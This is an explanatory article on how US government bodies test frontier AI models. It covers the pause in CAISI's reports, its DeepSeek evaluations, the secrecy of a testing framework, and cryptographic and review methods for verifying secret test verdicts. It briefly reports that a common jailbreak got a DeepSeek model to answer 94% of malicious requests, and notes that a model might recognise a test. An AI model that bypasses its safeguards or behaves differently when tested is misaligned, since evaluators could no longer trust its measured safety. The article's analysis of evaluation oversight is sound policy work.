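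### The reports CAISI stopped publishing

American testers used to publish results for American models too. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the June order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to work with other agencies. The White House statement quoted by Gizmodo does not mention the pause.

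Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

Budd also read the order's most loosely worded clause differently from earlier commentators. On Budd's reading, the "determination" that belongs to the NSA director is when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If so, the director controls who hears a result, even if someone else decides which models are covered.

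Some work still came out during the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a public report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so staff were still working on it more than five weeks after the Journal's story. In October Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

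NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, which may explain the July exception. Americans can read their government's assessments of several Chinese models but not its recent assessments of the American models most of them use. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates". The scores may all be correct, but when a tester publishes mainly on foreign competitors, outsiders can't tell whether it would be as hard on a domestic company.

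### The DeepSeek evaluations

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the same files that CAISI tested. This makes CAISI's reports on these models the best available sample of the centre's work.

The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards), the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

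CAISI (2026) reported in May that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI used a method from school examinations to get a single measure of ability. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, which here came from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

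CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI got the eight-month figure by finding an older American model, GPT-5, with roughly V4 Pro's ability.

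CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But the individual scores show how much of the verdict an outsider could repeat. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good.

| Benchmark | Can outsiders get the questions? | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
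|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 46% | 32%, estimated from part of the test |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only a few outside parties | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro also did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. The two widest gaps are on the tests with restricted questions. CAISI's explanation is that developers may have trained their models on public questions, intentionally or not. This is a good explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it without the questions CAISI is withholding.

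The American half of the comparison can also be hard to repeat. For the capability tests in its July report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get those versions, so their own tests might produce lower scores.

No outside group seems to have published a full repeat of CAISI's tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found V4 Pro's safeguards very weak but did not measure how far the model lagged. CAISI put the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June, level with that of Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. AISI's tests that summer loosely support this, putting the best open-weight models four to seven months behind at cyber tasks. The two bodies share some software, so they could share an error, but their agreement is still better evidence than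 either government's word alone.

Disagreements between evaluators are also informative. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. In July it disclosed that scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An outsider who got a lower score could check whether the missing prompt was the cause, but nobody can do this kind of check on a score from the NSA.

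### The framework in court

In August the White House withheld the framework's text, testing metrics and starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A watchdog then sued, accusing the administration of hiding a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

In mid-September, after the first batch of blacked-out pages, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms companies receive for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. Its lead lawyer told Marcus she expected to agree on a timetable with the government very soon. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*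 reports that the administration declined to hand over the key documents despite an agreement that month.

In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 AI framework records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists each withheld document and the legal ground for withholding it. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

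Even so, the index is the most informative document about the framework that the government has released. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government told AI companies which partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules. The government drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a hospital or bank with no existing link to a leading developer had little chance of being chosen. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May as its legal authority, and it withheld that order too.

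The government's main argument also seems to have changed. In August an official described the framework as unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only properly classified material. It warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, though under stricter rules than usual. They may have done so here, or only part of the framework may be classified.

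A judge can read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. That would give the public an independent opinion on the secrecy but not on the testing, because a lawfully classified framework could still give testers too little time or the wrong tests.

### Models that officials may have rejected

VandeHei reported on 6 December that officials had rejected or pulled back several models, but gave no details that anyone could check. VandeHei, who approves of the arrangement, and Protect Democracy, which is suing over it, describe it in almost the same words.

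If the report is right, specialists may have found real dangers and persuaded companies to hold back their models. But officials could also have stopped a harmless model because of a faulty test, or delayed one to help a competitor, and the public would have seen nothing in any of these cases. Companies also postpone launches for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't identify the rejections from release dates. The rejections therefore add nothing to a public track record, even if the decisions were good.

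The government could start by publishing a count of the AI models it tests. Yearly public reports show how many applications the US court that authorises secret intelligence surveillance receives and refuses. It refuses so few that critics have called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge replied that about a quarter of the applications over one three-month period had changed substantially before the court ruled on them. A count of AI models would therefore need to include the number that officials assessed, the number that companies changed or delayed, and the number that officials tried to stop altogether. The total matters because three rejections out of four models would suggest a very different programme from three out of 60.

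### Encryption weaknesses disclosed in December

The secrecy about encryption did end. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA had issued its own warning a few days earlier, sooner than the companies expected.

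This secret gave defenders a head start, and the information released when it ended gave a bank that had put off moving to the newer standards a reason to hurry. Outsiders still can't check the mathematics, but they will be able to if the companies publish it or someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately, which makes another discovery fairly likely and is a reason not to count on such a secret lasting for years.

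The NSA's benchmark has no public end date. Under the general rules for classified information, an official normally sets a date or event for declassification, often ten years away and sometimes 25. Even ten years of secrecy is far too long for an AI test, because many generations of models would be released in that time. It might be better to declassify when open-weight models pass the threshold. Attackers would have the ability by then, so the government could publish the old threshold and its past decisions with much less risk. It might still need to hide test questions that revealed which weaknesses worried it.

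### Ways to support a verdict without revealing the secret

Testers can **publish the method and keep the questions secret**. CAISI does this with PortBench, explaining that a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language and that hidden test cases then check whether the new version works. A programmer can judge from that description whether the test is sensible. The NSA could similarly state its token budgets, the number of tasks, how long staff spent on elicitation and how often they repeated each run. Outsiders could use these details to spot a weak test, but not to confirm that staff had followed the method or reported the scores correctly.

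**A cleared reviewer** could check that. In 2006, for example, JASON, the scientific advisers who reviewed QMU, examined the nuclear laboratories' classified research on how plutonium ages and published an unclassified summary. They found that, as far as the plutonium was concerned, most types of primary would last at least 100 years. This clear answer mattered to Congress because it affected how urgently the country needed to make new pits. The public saw no secret data but could read the conclusion and knew who had reached it.

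For an AI model, a reviewer could say whether the test logs supported the NSA's verdict and whether the threshold had changed. The reader would still have to trust the reviewer's skill and freedom to object. Officials check such summaries for classified material before release, and they could remove embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones. Officials also decide whether the reviewer gets work. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with JASON, and the NNSA had to step in to keep the group going. One safeguard would be to agree in advance that the reviewer will publish one of three short statements on a fixed date: the work was sound, it was not, or the reviewer did not see enough to judge. People would then notice if no statement appeared.

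#### Sealed predictions

A tester can also prove later that it made a prediction before the outcome. It puts the prediction, m, and a long random number, r, through a hash function. This is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The tester publishes only the string, H(r, m). A year later it reveals m and r, and anyone can run the same procedure to check whether they produce the published string.

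Nobody knows a practical way to find a different prediction that gives the same string, so the tester can't change its prediction afterwards. The random number matters because many predictions are easy to guess. If the NSA hashed only the words "covered" or "not covered", anyone could hash both and see which matched.

Sealed predictions would help with the missing track record, but a tester could still cheat by sealing two opposite predictions for each model and later opening only the correct one. To prevent this, the tester would have to number its predictions, publish only one sealed prediction per model and name a date for opening it. Everyone would count an unopened prediction as wrong. If the text had to stay classified, the tester could open it for an inspector or a congressional committee, who would publicly confirm the match.

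A sealed prediction proves only that certain words existed on a certain date. The tester might have guessed, or the model might have recognised the test. But a long run of correct, specific predictions would be hard to explain by luck, and outsiders could count them without understanding the tests.

#### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms control inspectors sometimes need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method for this in *Nature*. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

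The host country provides a reference warhead and the object to be checked. Inspectors send neutrons through each one into a grid of detectors. Normally this would produce a picture of the inside, so the host first secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a matching object will bring them all to the same total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 300 with the reference warhead there. The host preloads 700. A matching object adds about 300, so this detector shows about 1,000, as does every other. The inspectors see a flat picture that contains no design information. If the object lets 450 through instead, the total is 1,150. That difference of 150 stands out because random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32.

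The host might try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. A host who has prepared one false set has an even chance of being caught each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping ten rounds.

The method shows that the object matches the reference, but not that either would explode. Inspectors also need a reason to believe the reference is genuine, so they might pick it at random from a deployed missile.

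Matching the system in use to the one that was tested is easier for AI, because a model's weights are a file. A tester could hash the file it tested, and an auditor at the company could check that the servers were running a file with the same hash. This would rule out a secret swap of the weights. It would not cover the safeguards, tools and instructions that the company adds, and it would not show that the model is safe.

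Cryptographers have taken the idea further. In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues showed how to prove that a particular hidden model had achieved a stated score on a test, though the computation required rises steeply for large models. Another approach is to run a secret test on a secret model inside protected hardware, so that the tester never sees the model and the developer never sees the test. Before the pause, according to NIST, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of work. With either approach, outsiders could be confident that a tester had not invented a score of 30%. They would still need a description of how the tester ran the model, or a reviewer who had watched, to know whether better tools or a larger token budget would have raised the score to 55%.
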